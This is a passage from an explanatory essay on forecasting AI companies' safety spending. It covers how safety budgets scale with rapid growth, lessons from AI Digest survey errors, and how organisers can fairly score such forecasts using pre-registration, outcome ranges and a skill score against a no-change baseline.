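The next table shows this for a developer whose total spending is 1.9 times the forecast, the same ratio as for revenue in 2025. As before, the panel had forecast $500 million for safety out of $10 billion in total.

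| How the safety budget responds | Safety dollars | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as forecast | $500 million | $19 billion | 2.6% |
| It rises half as fast as the total | $725 million | $19 billion | 3.8% |
| It rises as fast as the total | $950 million | $19 billion | 5.0% |
| It rises one and a half times as fast | $1,175 million | $19 billion | 6.2% |

Different parts of the safety budget probably belong in different rows. A company can rent more chips within months, but experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so spending on researchers is likely to lag behind a sudden boom. The cost of monitoring every query rises with use, so it should roughly keep up. The last row is plausible if the boom comes with frightening new capabilities that lead to new laws or make managers nervous.

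If research spending lags behind growth and nothing else changes, a panel that underestimates growth will tend to overestimate the share spent on safety. This is a modest reason to adjust such forecasts down during a boom. It would be a mistake to adjust them up because forecasts of AI revenue have been too low.

Past forecasts of percentages have erred in both directions. The AI Digest survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2 percent and the outcome was 0.625 percent, so people who worried about AI overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. If the same respondents forecast safety spending, they might also overestimate how much companies care. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4 percent of work tasks to be AI-assisted at the end of 2025, but the outcome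 was 5.7 percent. AI adoption was growing with the boom much more than public concern was.

An organiser can learn why a forecast of safety spending was wrong by asking panelists to forecast both the company's total spending and the share that goes to safety. If only the total was wrong, the panel misjudged the company's growth. If the share was wrong, it misjudged the company's priorities, which most readers of a safety-spending forecast want to know about.

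### Making a fair comparison

The first proper test of a safety-spending forecast will probably come when a developer publishes its safety spending for a full year. An organiser who prepares for that can avoid most of the problems in the cases above.

Before the outcome is known, the organiser should save every panelist's answers, the rule for combining them and the date, and publish the aggregate or give a copy to someone independent. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a rule, such as the trimmed mean, after seeing which one came closest. The date matters because a year's spending is much harder to forecast in January than in December, so a panel that can update until the last day will look more skilful than one that can't.

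The background figures on the form should also stay the same while a survey is open. The AI Digest changed the reference scores on its form several weeks after its survey opened, when OpenAI announced results for its new o3 model. The best score listed for one coding benchmark at the time of the forecast went from 55 to 71.7 percent, and Epoch AI found that some respondents had reasoned from the older number. On a safety-spending form, panelists who saw different "current" shares would in effect be answering different questions. If an important figure comes out while the survey is open, the organiser should close the survey and start a new one.

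The published figure has to cover the same activities and period as the forecast and use the same total, as in the sample question about Anthropic's 2027 share. If it doesn't, the question should be void unless the company supplies the numbers needed to convert the figure.

A forecast also can't be compared with an outcome if the company stops measuring what the question asked about. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, one of four categories in the company's safety framework. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question could never be resolved. The same could happen to a question about safety spending if a developer merged its safety team into product development. Listing the activities in the question, instead of using the company's name for a department, helps because the activities will usually continue under another name.

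The unaudited figure a company discloses is an estimate, so the organiser should treat it as a range and decide beforehand how wide that range should be. One approach is to leave out all mixed-purpose training for the low end and count half of it for the high end. Another is to ask an outside evaluator for the range.

The range is narrow enough to show which of two forecasts was closer if it lies entirely above or below their midpoint. An outcome above the midpoint is closer to the higher forecast. For example, if the panel forecast 7 percent and a rival method forecast 5, the midpoint is 6 percent. If the range is 6.2 to 7.8 percent, the panel did better whatever the exact outcome. If the range is 5 to 8 percent, either forecast could have been closer, so the result is a draw. A narrow range matters more when the forecasts are close together. If they were 3 and 15 percent, a range of 5 to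 8 would be enough to show that the lower forecast was closer, because the range is entirely below the midpoint of 9.

**Compare with "no change".** The panel should have to beat a forecast that anybody could make for free. For a share, this is simply the last known share. The panel's skill can be measured as:

skill = 1 − (panel's error / no-change forecast's error)

A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it was no better than assuming no change, and a negative number means it was worse. Suppose last year's share was 5 percent and the panel forecast 7 percent. If the outcome was 6.5 percent, the panel missed by 0.5 points and the no-change assumption missed by 1.5, so the skill is 0.67. If the outcome was 5.5 percent, the skill is −2, even though the panel missed by only 1.5 points.

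When companies grow this fast, a forecast that dollar amounts won't change is too easy to beat. The AI Digest's respondents missed revenue by almost half, yet on a logarithmic scale their skill was about 0.6 against a forecast that revenue would stay at $6.4 billion. A tougher benchmark for safety dollars is the last known safety share multiplied by the company's actual total, once that is public. In the earlier example, a constant 5 percent share of $30 billion would have given $1.5 billion, against an outcome of $900 million. This benchmark uses information that the panel didn't have, so it is best for finding the source of the error. For a fair comparison, the organiser should replace the actual total with a forecast made on the same day as the panel's.

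Once there are at least two earlier figures, the organiser should add a benchmark that extends their trend, and should write down its rule in advance. For revenue, tripling the corrected starting figure would have been more accurate than the survey's median, but doubling it would have been less accurate. An organiser who chose between these rules after seeing the outcome could make the panel look either good or bad.

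One comparison will provide very little evidence of the panel's skill. If the panel and the no-change rule were equally good, the panel would beat the rule in five independent comparisons in a row about 3 percent of the time, so five wins would be fairly good evidence of skill. But five developers in the same year don't provide five independent comparisons, since their safety shares may move together. With one full-year figure per developer each year, a convincing record would take until the early 2030s.
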